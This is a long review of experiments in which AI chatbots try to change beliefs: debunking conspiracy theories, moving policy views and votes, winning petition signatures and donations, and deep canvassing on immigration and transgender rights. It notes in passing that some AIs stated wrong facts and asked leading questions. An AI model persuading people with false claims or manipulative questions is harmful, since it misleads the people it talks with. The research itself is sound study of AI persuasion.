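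Another way to test whether people defer to machines is to hide from them that they are talking with one. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025), the psychologist Esther Boissin and colleagues, including the same three researchers, had 955 people discuss a doubtful belief with GPT-4o for two rounds. They told some participants they were talking with an AI and others "an expert", and separately varied whether the AI wrote in its usual style or a more human one. Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, reports that belief fell by about 12 points for conspiracy theories and 6 for other unsupported ideas, such as unconventional theories about disease. Neither the label nor the style made a measurable difference.

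The label did not convince everyone. Only 45% of the "expert" group described their partner as human when asked afterwards, and 21% said it might have been an AI. If many people in both groups suspected they were talking to an AI, the experiment would tend to underestimate any effect of the label.

Ballot and colleagues found that, among 554 people who believed a conspiracy theory about Covid-19, belief fell more when they thought they were talking with a person than when they thought they were talking with an AI. It fell by 12.9 points in the first group and 7.1 in the second, and rose slightly in the control group. The difference between the first two groups was 5.9 points, with an interval from 2.6 to 9.2.

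Participants also rated their partner as more neutral when they thought it was human, the opposite of what the trust-in-machines explanation assumes. This difference could statistically account for almost two-thirds of the gap. But the researchers did not vary perceived neutrality at random, and people may rate a partner as more neutral because that partner has just persuaded them.

These two studies differ on whether an AI label reduces persuasion, but neither found that it increases persuasion. They don't show that the source is irrelevant, because people also tend to defer to experts, so both studies compared one fairly credible speaker with another. Boissin told Dolan that her team planned to test an AI framed as adversarial or untrustworthy, which would be much more informative.

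### Arguing when few facts exist

An AI debunking the claim that the moon landing was faked can use decades of other people's work, but it has very little to use against conspiracy theories about an assassination attempt that has just happened. If facts alone change people's minds, the AI should be much less effective in the second case.

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* covers two such experiments by Costello, Rabb and colleagues. They ran the first within days of the July 2024 attempt on Donald Trump's life and the second about a week after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The 1,514 participants analysed had all expressed at least some suspicion of a plot. Half discussed their theory with Google's Gemini for at least five rounds, a quarter read a fact sheet with 15 sourced items about the event, and a quarter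 debated cats and dogs with the AI.

Because the events happened after Gemini was trained, the researchers gave it confirmed facts, debunked rumours and a list of open questions. It still insisted in 34 of the Kirk conversations that Kirk had not been murdered. Excluding those conversations made no real difference to the immediate results.

| Effect of the dialogue on the person's own theory | Trump attempt | Kirk killing |
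|---|---|---|
| Believers | 472 | 1,042 |
| Compared with unrelated chat | 7.0 points | 7.5 points |
| Compared with the fact sheet | 5.6 points | 6.5 points |

The AI argued differently in the two experiments. In the one about the man who shot at Trump, whose motives were almost entirely unknown, the AI relied less on facts and logic than it had with the classic theories. It more often pointed out how much was still unknown, asked open-ended questions, and urged people to check credible sources. More information was available about Kirk's killer, and the AI's approach there was closer to its usual one. Still, the effects were almost the same in both experiments.

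So "evidence" is too narrow a name for what changes people's minds. Even with few facts, the AI could argue directly that an unanswered question is not a sign of a cover-up and that nobody had produced evidence of one. The effect was smaller than the 13 points in the second *Just the facts* experiment, but it is hard to say whether the shortage of facts reduced it, because the models and theories also differed. The researchers also counted people as believers when their written answers only hinted at a plot, and those people started near the middle of the scale, so their belief had less room to fall. The researchers also suggest that belief in a week-old theory is not yet firm, and that believers have little evidence of their own to defend.

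### The same kind of facts as a list

Subtracting one row of the table from the other gives the effect of the fact sheet, which was about one point in each experiment. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* attributes to Cornell University the claim that the chatbot was five to seven times as effective. That ratio comes from dividing by the fact sheet's very small effect, so the difference in points is a better guide.

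In the Trump experiment, the debunking conversation's advantage over the fact sheet is less certain than it appears, because 32 people dropped out during the conversation and none while reading the sheet. The researchers assumed the dropouts had not changed their minds, but under the most pessimistic assumptions about them, the result is compatible with no advantage. In the larger Kirk experiment, the advantage remains even under the most pessimistic assumptions.

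A list of facts did almost nothing, while a single message written for one reader kept most of the effect of a conversation. These results suggest that the fit between the evidence and the person's reasons matters more than the chance to reply. However, the comparison is across experiments, and the fact sheet differed from a tailored message in other ways. It listed what was known about the event and left readers to work out what that implied for their theory, whereas the AI explained the implications.

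### Later effects on new theories

The researchers also checked whether participants had become more sceptical in general. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, another gunman was found hiding on his property. Among the 270 believers who returned for a survey, those who had talked with the debunking AI had about half the odds of thinking that the truth about this second incident would be hidden from most people.

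An earlier abstract of *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* described these people as "half as likely" to believe the new theories, but half the odds is a smaller difference. If 60% of the comparison group believed a theory, half the odds would mean that 43% of these people believed it, rather than 30%.

The Kirk follow-up was larger (872 people) and preregistered. It found no effect on theories about a mass shooting at a Michigan church (a difference of 0.5 points, with an interval from −3.3 to 2.4). People who had talked with the debunking AI rated their belief in general conspiracy claims 3.3 points lower, but this difference shrank to 2.3 points and was no longer significant after an adjustment for who returned for the follow-up. I put more weight on this second follow-up, so a lasting effect on new theories remains doubtful.

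### How this compares with older methods

In a meta-analysis of 56 samples totalling 27,996 people, Lukasz Stasielowicz of the University of Salzburg found that earlier interventions had an average standardised effect of 0.16. The breaking-news dialogues had effects of 0.37 and 0.38 compared with unrelated chat, and the single message in *Just the facts* had an effect of 0.69. As in the 2024 study, part of that advantage comes from including only believers. The fact sheet's effect, roughly 0.05 to 0.07, was smaller than the average for earlier interventions.

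*Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* (Dolan, 2026) reports that Stasielowicz found larger effects when an intervention checked a theory's specific claims, offered another explanation of the event, or addressed the same belief that the researchers then measured. Ridicule and lessons in general scepticism were less effective. Most of this evidence predates chatbots, and it agrees with the AI experiments. It is not strong evidence, because many of the studies were small, had a high risk of bias, and measured belief only once, straight after the intervention.

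In the Trump experiment, the AI often urged caution, but it applied that caution to one person's theory about one event. This is different from teaching a rule and hoping that people will use it, so the experiment need not conflict with the finding about general scepticism.

### Manner and content

The AI's friendliness seems to have contributed little. When the researchers told it to inform people rather than persuade them, it built much less rapport, but belief fell just as far. Ballot and colleagues had an AI rewrite messages to pass as human, telling it to cut compliments and sympathetic openings and go straight to the counterarguments. People who thought they were talking with a person moved by almost 13 points.

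A brisk manner is much milder than a hostile one, and nobody in these experiments told an AI to mock people or call them fools. Even the debate version of *Just the facts* changed only the participants' instructions, not the AI's, and participants still read that the AI was "neutral and non-judgmental". The experiments therefore don't test Catharine Beecher's objection, which was to rebuke.

These experiments are not much of a test of gradual engagement either. The AI without evidence had to tell people they were wrong without giving reasons, and the ban on critical thinking kept it from helping them examine their own reasons. A deep canvasser would work under neither constraint. This AI was as friendly as the standard one and told far more stories, but it still did poorly, which shows that sympathy is a poor substitute for reasons once the AI has said it disagrees. An AI that withheld its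 verdict and asked good questions might do better or worse.

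## Does open argument by an AI also move policy opinions and votes?

An AI arguing that the moon landing happened can rely on facts, but facts alone don't settle policy questions. One such question is whether students who are in the United States illegally should pay the lower fees that state colleges charge residents. Two people can agree on every fact, including what the discount would cost, and still disagree about what is fair.

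This also means that the AI can argue for either side. When belief in a conspiracy theory falls, people have usually moved closer to the truth. But a ten-point rise in agreement with a policy shows only that the AI was persuasive, since the same model with the opposite instructions might have moved the same people the other way.

Direct argument might be expected to do worse with policy opinions and votes, because most adults have heard the arguments about tax or immigration many times, and many take their positions from a party they are loyal to. According to theories of politically motivated reasoning, facts are unlikely to do much to persuade such people, and appeals to their identity or values should work better.

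### From single messages to conversations

Research from 2023 and 2024 mostly tested static messages. A model wrote a short text about a policy, and researchers measured how far it moved readers' opinions, often compared with a human-written one. Results were mixed on whether tailoring the text to the reader made it more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, pointed out that such tests could understate how persuasive a chatbot can be, because a fixed text can't respond to a reader's concerns. They also criticised OpenAI for judging its o1 model mainly by how persuasive people thought its messages were, which is a poor guide to whether they change minds.

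*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025, tested conversations on a far larger scale. Its three experiments collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 UK adults, some of whom took part more than once. The preprint gives 76,977 as the number of participants. People chatted with one of 19 language models, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. The researchers told the model which position to argue for, from a politically balanced set of 707 positions.

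The persuasive conversations had an average effect of 9.4 points. That average covers eight persuasion strategies, some gentler than open argument, so it does not measure open argument alone. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would have an effect of 15.9 points.

Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. But how developers refined a model after this initial training could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o, released about seven months apart and probably the same size, had effects of 8.6 points (the older) and 11.8 points (the newer). The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 draft replies would be most persuasive, and sent participants that reply. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about six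 points to nine, about the same as the older GPT-4o.

To test what conversation adds, the researchers had some participants read a 200-word message from the AI instead.

| Model | Message alone | Extra effect of a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.1 points | 2.94 points |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.9 points | 3.60 points |

The message alone had about two-thirds of the conversation's effect in both cases. This is close to the 79% found for a single tailored message about conspiracy theories. It is unclear how much of the conversation's extra effect comes from the exchange itself, because the conversations lasted nine minutes on average and let the AI make many more arguments than a 200-word message could.

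Personalisation made little difference. The researchers gave the AI each person's initial rating and their written reasons for it, and in other versions used details such as age and party in the model's training. Across all versions, this added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and no version added more than one point. Even an AI that knew nothing about a participant beforehand could respond to what they said during the chat, so the comparison measures only the benefit of having information about them in advance. The result therefore does not necessarily conflict with the conspiracy experiments, where fitting the evidence to the person's own reasons apparently mattered a lot.

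In a follow-up to the first experiment, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month. If GPT-4o's immediate effect was around nine points, that amounts to three or four points.

### Candidates in three elections

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) report experiments they ran during the 2024 presidential election in the United States and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. According to *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary in *Science*, these experiments had more than 5,800 participants, and another 500 took part in an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics.

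Each participant in the election experiments exchanged a few rounds of messages with an AI that advocated one of the two leading candidates, chosen at random, so some people heard arguments for their own candidate and others for the opponent. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the attempt was open and direct.

The American experiment had more than 2,000 participants and conversations of about six minutes. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that the AI supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters an average of 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. A few conversations went much further, but with such a small average shift, they can't have been typical. In one that The Spokesman-Review describes, the AI brought up the Trump Organization's $1.6 million fine for tax fraud,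 and a Trump supporter ended by saying that Harris was starting to look trustworthy and might get their vote. The AI supporting Trump got a Harris-leaning voter to concede that they should have been more open-minded about him.

Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that the AI also moved people in Canada and Poland towards the candidate they had liked less. It strengthened the views of people who already supported its candidate, but had more effect on those who opposed them. This may be partly because committed supporters start near the top of the scale and have little room to move.

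The 3.9-point effect is small compared with those in the conspiracy experiments but large for campaigning, since Lin and colleagues found that the effects they measured on candidate preference exceeded the usual effects of video advertisements.

Lin and colleagues also tested an AI barred from using facts, and it persuaded people less. Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* adds that fact-based arguments worked better than discussion of the candidates' personalities, though some of the AI's facts were wrong. This matches the result for the AI without evidence in *Just the facts*, but it is more surprising in an election, where one might expect personality and party to matter more than evidence. As in that experiment, barring an AI from using facts is a poor test of listening and asking questions.

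PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated* reports that about a third of the shift remained in follow-up surveys more than a month later, slightly less than in the policy experiments. Because ballots are secret, no experiment of this kind can check whether a conversation changed someone's actual vote. The researchers relied instead on what people said about the candidates and how they intended to vote.

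### AI against professional persuaders

An effect of nine points is easier to judge beside what a skilled human could achieve in the same text chat. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, first released in June 2026 as *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, makes that comparison. UK adults each discussed one of ten policies by text with either an AI or a human, without being told which. The researchers instructed the AI to persuade by providing information, so this was a test of direct argument.

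The researchers worked hard to find good human opponents. One group had come through a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight hours of paid time researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising company and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

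| Human persuaders | Number | Effect of the humans | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey participants | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

Debaters were coached in two four-hour sessions with the AI that had beaten them. They could read its instructions, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterward, they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their effect improved by only an estimated one point, which could easily be chance.

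The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

The restricted AI made about 12 fact-checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect. This suggests that the AI is more persuasive because it supplies more information. But the restriction reduced the AI's speed, word count and number of claims at the same time, so the experiment can't show that the number of claims alone caused the difference in persuasion.

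The result also conflicts with *Just the facts*, in which an AI with shorter replies lowered conspiracy belief at least as much. The difference in topic may explain this. Someone's belief in a conspiracy theory may depend on two or three pieces of supposed evidence, and extra facts add little once the AI has addressed those. A policy has many possible advantages, so an AI that lists more of them is more likely to mention one that matters to the listener. The researchers mention this as one possible explanation, along with the simpler one that a long list of arguments looks like a strong case.

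The human persuaders reported relying more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and listening than on facts in 71% of their conversations. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones, but this is only weak evidence about which approach works better because the persuaders chose their own approach.

The humans were also typing to strangers and could not paste in prepared text. The experiment did not test doorstep canvassing, where people can see and hear the canvasser and may trust them as a neighbour.

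### Petitions and donations

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI could get people to act, which takes more commitment than changing a rating on a scale. In two experiments with 14,779 adults in the UK, the AI tried to persuade each person to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To count as having signed, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

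The conversation raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a chat about a neutral topic. It also led people in the first experiment to give the organisation an average of £0.08 more from a bonus payment.

The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. In the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. With only 15 versions, the true correlation could be between about −0.5 and 0.5, but there was no clear relationship in the second experiment either. There, instructing the AI to argue with facts about the issue was among the best for changing opinions and the worst for signatures, at 16.2 points. An AI that could combine this with other techniques, such as asking for a small commitment first or helping the person plan how to act, reached 23.7 points.

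Direct argument still produced many signatures, so the results do not show that facts fail to move people to act. The conversations seem to have had two separate effects. Opinions changed mostly among people who did not yet support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. Those supporters needed a prompt to act more than they needed reasons.

In another experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans*, people received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Before deciding, they chatted with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a company that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with a control group that talked about something else, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence.

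The researchers had told the AI to explain concretely what a donation achieves, so it outperformed the canvassers using facts about the effect of giving rather than about the cause in general. Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers. This makes it harder to attribute the result to information alone, although people who had just decided to give may have rated the whole conversation more favorably for that reason.

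Giving away part of an unexpected pound is real behaviour, but setting up a monthly payment would cost more and require the person to stay persuaded.

### What was left months later

Participants in the comparison with experts were invited back in September 2026. Of those who had discussed policies, 2,782 rated them again, between five and ten months after the conversation. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the humans' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

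About 14% of the AI's effect therefore remained. Together with the results at one month, this suggests that political opinions keep drifting back after the first few weeks. The decline is much steeper than the original conspiracy study found over two months. A plausible reason is that few people hear fresh arguments for a moon-landing hoax in an ordinary week, while almost everyone hears both sides of a political issue.

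The remaining 1.9 points are still some evidence of a real change, because a wish to please the researchers is unlikely to last that long. However, the follow-up was not preregistered, and the estimate is small enough that I would not rely much on its exact size.

The participants in the charity experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after their conversation and decided again how much to give. By then, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on donations.

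### Would anyone choose to have these conversations?

Everyone in these experiments had agreed to take a survey for money, whereas a voter who sees a campaign's chatbot online can ignore it and never read its arguments. *The Levers of Political Persuasion* partly addresses this concern, since its participants had to stay for only two turns to be paid and stayed for seven on average. But they had already agreed to take part in a study, and most voters would never start a conversation with a campaign's chatbot.

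Chen and colleagues first ran a survey experiment with 5,198 Americans, in which a chatbot argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for lower tuition fees. Its instructions drew on training materials for canvassers, so it combined argument with listening and building rapport. Support was about 13 points higher right after the conversation and about 5 points higher five weeks later. A three-minute video of a teacher talking about his undocumented students was equally effective. In a second experiment on three policies, a newer model was no more effective than real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds.

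That result may be out of date. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the comparison with newer models and found that they outperformed standard campaign advertisements.

Chen and colleagues then looked for people who would talk to the chatbot outside a survey. They bought ads on Meta's platforms inviting users to talk to it. In a second campaign, they offered a dollar for taking part. They compared the cost of both campaigns with that of recruiting people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants.

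| Way of finding people | Cost per conversation | Estimated cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisement without payment | $3.68 | $74 |
| Advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |

The last column assumes that each conversation has the five-point effect that remained after five weeks, so it takes 20 conversations to win one extra supporter. The researchers put the cost of a YouTube video ad at $100 per persuaded voter, which makes the chatbot look cheaper.

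That comparison strongly favors the chatbot. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of a video's effect in a survey would survive in the real world and used the lowest answer, 1%, but assumed that the chatbot would keep 100% of its effect. With the experts' median answer of 14%, the video would cost only about $7 per persuaded voter. Nobody knows how much of the chatbot's effect would be lost, but some probably would be, because the researchers' reading of the transcripts suggested that the Prolific participants were more persuadable or more willing to engage than the people who came from Meta.

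Reaching enough people is the bigger obstacle. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering a dollar, only 73 (under 1%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Chen and colleagues calculated that showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would win about 57,000 votes. They thought even this might be too high, because people tend to respond better to a university than to other sponsors.

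A campaign that used a chatbot to persuade voters would also face some disapproval. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the US and UK to imagine a campaign contacting them about an issue they cared about, through either a human or an AI chatbot. People judged the contact more harshly when it came from an AI, and also when its purpose was to persuade them, so an openly persuasive chatbot would be judged more harshly for both reasons.

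Some people talk to chatbots about politics on their own initiative. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a survey of 2,499 UK adults around the 2024 general election, in which 32% of chatbot users, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters, said they had used one for political information. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* cites surveys in which 10 to 15% of Americans used chatbots to learn about elections.

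These users have already chosen to talk to an AI, which almost nobody did on Meta. But they went to a general assistant with a question, and in most cases no one had instructed it to persuade them to take a particular side. The experiments measured the effect of AIs that had such instructions. Their results would apply most directly if a company gave these instructions to an assistant that millions of people already consult, since it would not need advertisements to find an audience.

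## What happens when the AI asks, listens or tells stories instead of arguing?

The AIs that disagreed with people without giving facts were a poor test of the conciliatory persuasion that Catharine Beecher recommended. The best evidence for her approach comes from human canvassers in the United States, and several research teams have since built chatbots that copy the canvassers' methods.

### Stories on the doorstep

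One theory is that people resist persuasion to protect their self-image, because giving way means admitting a mistake and can feel like being manipulated. Kalla and Broockman (2019) argued in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* that stories get around this resistance better than arguments do. Someone told that immigrants are a small share of the population can answer that they still compete for jobs, but it is harder to dispute what happened to a particular person. A story also seems less like an attempt to persuade. Listening without judgment should help too, because people have less to defend when nobody is attacking them.

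Kalla and Broockman tested this in three field experiments, in which 230 canvassers spoke with 6,869 voters. The first, in Tennessee and California before the 2018 midterm elections, was about unauthorised immigrants. In the full conversation, canvassers asked for the voter's opinion and talked about an immigrant they knew, or about themselves if they were immigrants. They then asked the voter to describe a time when someone had shown them compassion when they needed it. They did not criticise anything the voter said, however hostile. Finally, they corrected common misconceptions and explained why they supported policies that help immigrants. A second group of voters had the same conversation without the stories, and a control group had a one-minute chat about another subject.

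The other two experiments were about transgender people. In one, canvassers showed voters a video of a transgender woman describing how a restaurant manager had tried to make her use the men's toilet. In the other, canvassers spoke to voters by phone.

| Conversation | Subject | Average length | Effect (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal stories and arguments | Immigrants | 11 minutes | 0.08 |
| Arguments without stories | Immigrants | 5 minutes | 0.02 |
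| Personal stories, video and arguments | Transgender people | 10.5 minutes | 0.08 |
| Video and arguments | Transgender people | 7.7 minutes | 0.08 |
| Personal stories and arguments by phone | Transgender people | 6.6 minutes | 0.04 |

These effects combine prejudice against the group with opposition to policies that would help it, averaged over all the follow-up surveys. Only the 0.02 effect is indistinguishable from zero. In the immigration experiment, the conversation with stories had a significantly larger effect than the one without, and the effect was still present in the last survey, about four and a half months later on average. Voters who had the conversation with stories strongly supported 33% of the pro-immigrant policies in the survey, compared with 29% in the control group.

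The immigration experiment shows that adding stories made a persuasive visit more effective. It can't show that stories work better than arguments, because every conversation in the table included arguments. The conversation with stories also lasted more than twice as long, which could explain some of its advantage. Kalla and Broockman reply that lengthening the shorter conversation with other material would have created another difference between the groups. They also point out that the longer conversation did no better than the shorter one in the video experiment. This is some evidence that length doesn't explain the effect, but the video experiment was too small to rule out a meaningful difference.

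An effect of 0.08 is small, equal to two points on a 0 to 100 scale with a standard deviation of 25. But the figure includes people who answered the door and then declined to talk. Among those who gave their opinion, the estimate is 0.12. The measurement was also stricter than in most chatbot experiments, where people answer the questions minutes after the conversation and in the same survey. These voters had joined what looked like a general opinion survey that never mentioned canvassing, and Kalla and Broockman found no sign that anyone connected the two, so few of them would have had a reason to give answers that pleased the canvasser.

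Deep canvassing is better known for lasting effects than for large ones. In the immigration experiment, the effect on policy views was 0.11 in the first survey and 0.08 in the last, so about 70% remained. A far smaller share of the effect lasted when AIs argued about British policies. This comparison favors the canvassers, because their first survey began four days after the visit, when some of the effect may already have faded. The effects remaining after several months look similar in size, at about two points each if the canvassers' scale had the spread assumed above.

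### Whether listening adds anything

Kalla and Broockman's canvassers combined stories with non-judgmental listening, so their experiments could not show which of the two mattered. Santoro and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Listen for a change?*. Trained canvassers had video calls of about ten minutes with 1,485 Americans. The calls were about lower university fees for unauthorised immigrants, according to Neuroscience News' *Listening Builds Trust, But Stories Change Minds*.

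For each call, the researchers randomly assigned whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and, separately, whether the canvasser practised attentive, non-judgmental listening. Some participants therefore got both, some got only one, and some got neither.

The story reduced prejudice and changed policy views, and the effects lasted at least five weeks. Good listening made people think better of the canvasser, feel less defensive and think more about the conversation, but it did not make the story more persuasive.

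Listening reduced defensiveness but did not increase persuasion, which is some evidence against the theory that defensiveness keeps people from changing their minds. The result is more consistent with the conspiracy experiments, in which the AI's efforts to build rapport contributed little. But everyone in the listening experiment had agreed to a video call, whereas a voter who feels judged on the doorstep can close the door. Listening may therefore still help a canvasser get the chance to tell a story.

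A chatbot has no immigrant friends and has never needed anyone's compassion, so it has to tell other people's stories. The video experiment suggests that this may not matter much, because the woman in the video was a stranger to both the canvasser and the voter. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) cites later work by Kalla and Broockman which found that the most important part of the technique was hearing about the experience of someone from the disliked group. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the three-minute video of a teacher talking about his undocumented students did as well as a persuasive chatbot, which also suggests that strangers' stories can be effective.

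### Deep canvassing by AI

In *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, Costello, Pennycook and colleagues tested whether a language model could hold a deep canvassing conversation. The team included all three researchers from the 2024 conspiracy study. They randomly assigned 1,108 American adults to a deep canvassing conversation about immigration or to one with the same structure about smartphones.

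Right after the immigration conversation, prejudice was lower (d = −0.12) and support for pro-immigration policies was higher (d = 0.14). Five weeks later, during the 2024 presidential election, prejudice was still 2.56 points lower on a 0 to 100 scale. If the standard deviation was about 25 points, that is a d of roughly −0.10, so most of the effect on prejudice remained. The abstract reports no five-week result for policy views.

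The immediate effects are about as large as the 0.12 effect that Kalla and Broockman estimated for voters who began a conversation. But the canvassers' figure is more impressive because it averages surveys taken over several months and comes from people who had not agreed to talk to anyone.

Costello and colleagues also looked at which parts of the conversation predicted the most change. The best predictor was a sequence in which the AI asked about the participant's own experience with immigration, the participant said they had none, and the AI told a concrete story about an immigrant. Exchanges that consisted only of information did not predict change.

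*Just the facts* found nearly the opposite. Factual rebuttal was the best predictor of belief change, and storytelling made almost no difference. Both findings are correlations, and people who readily admit they have no experience of a subject may be easier to persuade about it. But the contrast is plausible, because a conspiracy theory is a claim about what happened, so evidence can count directly against it, whereas dislike of a group may not depend on any one claim.

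The experiment had no group in which the AI argued for immigration without stories, so it can't show that deep canvassing works better for an AI than direct argument. Other experiments make that kind of comparison. *The Levers of Political Persuasion* included a deep canvassing prompt among its eight strategies, and PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) describes an experiment with a motivational interviewing group.

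### Matching a person's moral values

Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, combined deep canvassing with moral reframing, or arguing for a position from values the listener already holds. In November 2024, they gave Americans a questionnaire about five kinds of moral concern: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. They then randomly assigned 2,877 people to exchange about six messages with GPT-4o or to go straight to the final questions.

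The AI had each person's moral profile and instructions to increase their support for transgender rights. It was supposed to avoid arguing, look for common ground, affirm the person's values and connect them to transgender rights. It could tell simulated personal stories, and it finished by suggesting an action the person could take.

In one conversation, a participant began by saying they did not recognise people who see themselves as trans but could live with them. The AI asked whether the participant knew anyone who was transgender. The participant did, and had become more comfortable with them over time. The AI connected this with compassion and fairness, which the participant had rated highly, and asked whether transgender people should be treated with the same respect as everyone else. By the end, the participant had agreed that transgender people should be able to use the bathroom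 that matches their gender identity. The AI argued very little, but its questions were leading, and most people would find it hard to say no to the question about respect.

These are the results after adjusting for participants' starting views and for uneven drop-out:

| Measure | Right after | One week later (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards transgender people, 0 to 100 | 3.9 points | 1.7 points (−0.7 to 4.7) |
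| Agreement with transgender rights | 0.09 SD | 0.09 SD (−0.02 to 0.20) |
| Willingness to take action | 0.23 SD | 0.04 SD (−0.08 to 0.17) |

SD stands for standard deviation. All the immediate effects are statistically significant, but none of the later ones are. Crabtree and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence of lasting change. Their conclusion is most convincing for willingness to act, where the effect almost disappeared. The AI had been suggesting actions shortly before people answered survey questions about them, so some people may have answered just to be agreeable.

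The estimated effect on agreement with transgender rights, however, did not fall. It was no longer significant because only 1,155 people returned for the follow-up, too few to tell whether the effect had lasted. By the rule of thumb for sample sizes, reliably detecting an effect of 0.09 takes about 2,000 people per group, or somewhat fewer with good statistical adjustment.

Uneven dropout is a more serious problem because it affects even the immediate results. After random assignment, 12.2% of the AI group dropped out, compared with 1.5% of the control group. If the people most hostile to transgender rights quit when the AI raised the subject, those who remained would look more supportive even if the AI had persuaded nobody. When Crabtree and colleagues made the most unfavourable assumptions about the missing people, only the immediate effect on willingness to act stayed above zero. This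 is an extreme test, and milder corrections left the immediate results intact. Still, giving the control group a chat about smartphones would probably have reduced the problem.

In *Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents*, Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot on social media that chose from messages written in advance, including accounts of other people's experiences of anti-transgender prejudice. The estimated effects were positive after statistical adjustment, but people again dropped out unevenly, and the range of possible effects included zero.

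There is also little evidence that matching people's values helped. In about nine out of ten conversations, GPT-4o emphasized fairness most, whatever the participant valued. It used both of a person's top two values in 36% of conversations and neither in 16%. Warmth rose by about 4.8 points more when both matched than when neither did, but this difference was gone a week later. The study didn't assign matches at random, and it had no group whose conversations ignored their values. Views on transgender rights changed less among people who placed more value on purity, loyalty or authority. Perhaps the AI failed to appeal to those values, or perhaps these people would have resisted a better-matched case too.

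### Asking questions without giving a verdict

Deep canvassers ask questions, but they also say what they think. In street epistemology, the questioner asks how a person came to a belief and what doubts they have about it, without arguing against it. Supporters of the method had only anecdotes to show that it worked, because testing it in long conversations with many believers would have cost too much.

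One reason to expect asking questions to work is that people tend to overestimate how well they can explain things, and become less confident when they try. One well-known study found that asking people to explain how a policy worked made their views on it more moderate, but three later attempts to repeat the finding failed.

Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024), in *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks*, tested the method on a sample of 2,036 Americans. Participants rated seven conspiracy theories from 0 to 10, and from those a person rated 6 or higher, the researchers picked the one rated closest to 8. They then randomly assigned people to one of three tasks. One group talked with a chatbot that asked first for their reasons for believing the theory and then for their doubts. The other two groups worked without a chatbot, one writing down their doubts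 and the other their reasons.

Belief fell significantly after all three tasks, and the drops did not differ significantly between tasks. The chatbot therefore showed no advantage over a text box. If anything, belief fell most in the group that wrote down its doubts.

The bigger uncertainty is whether any of the tasks had an effect, because every group did a task between its two ratings of a theory. The researchers selected beliefs that people had just rated highly, and such ratings tend to drift down through regression to the mean. The results would look the same whether the three tasks worked equally well or had no effect and the ratings drifted equally. Belief fell even among people who had only listed reasons in its favour. Trying to explain the theory may have exposed gaps in their understanding, but drift is a simpler explanation.

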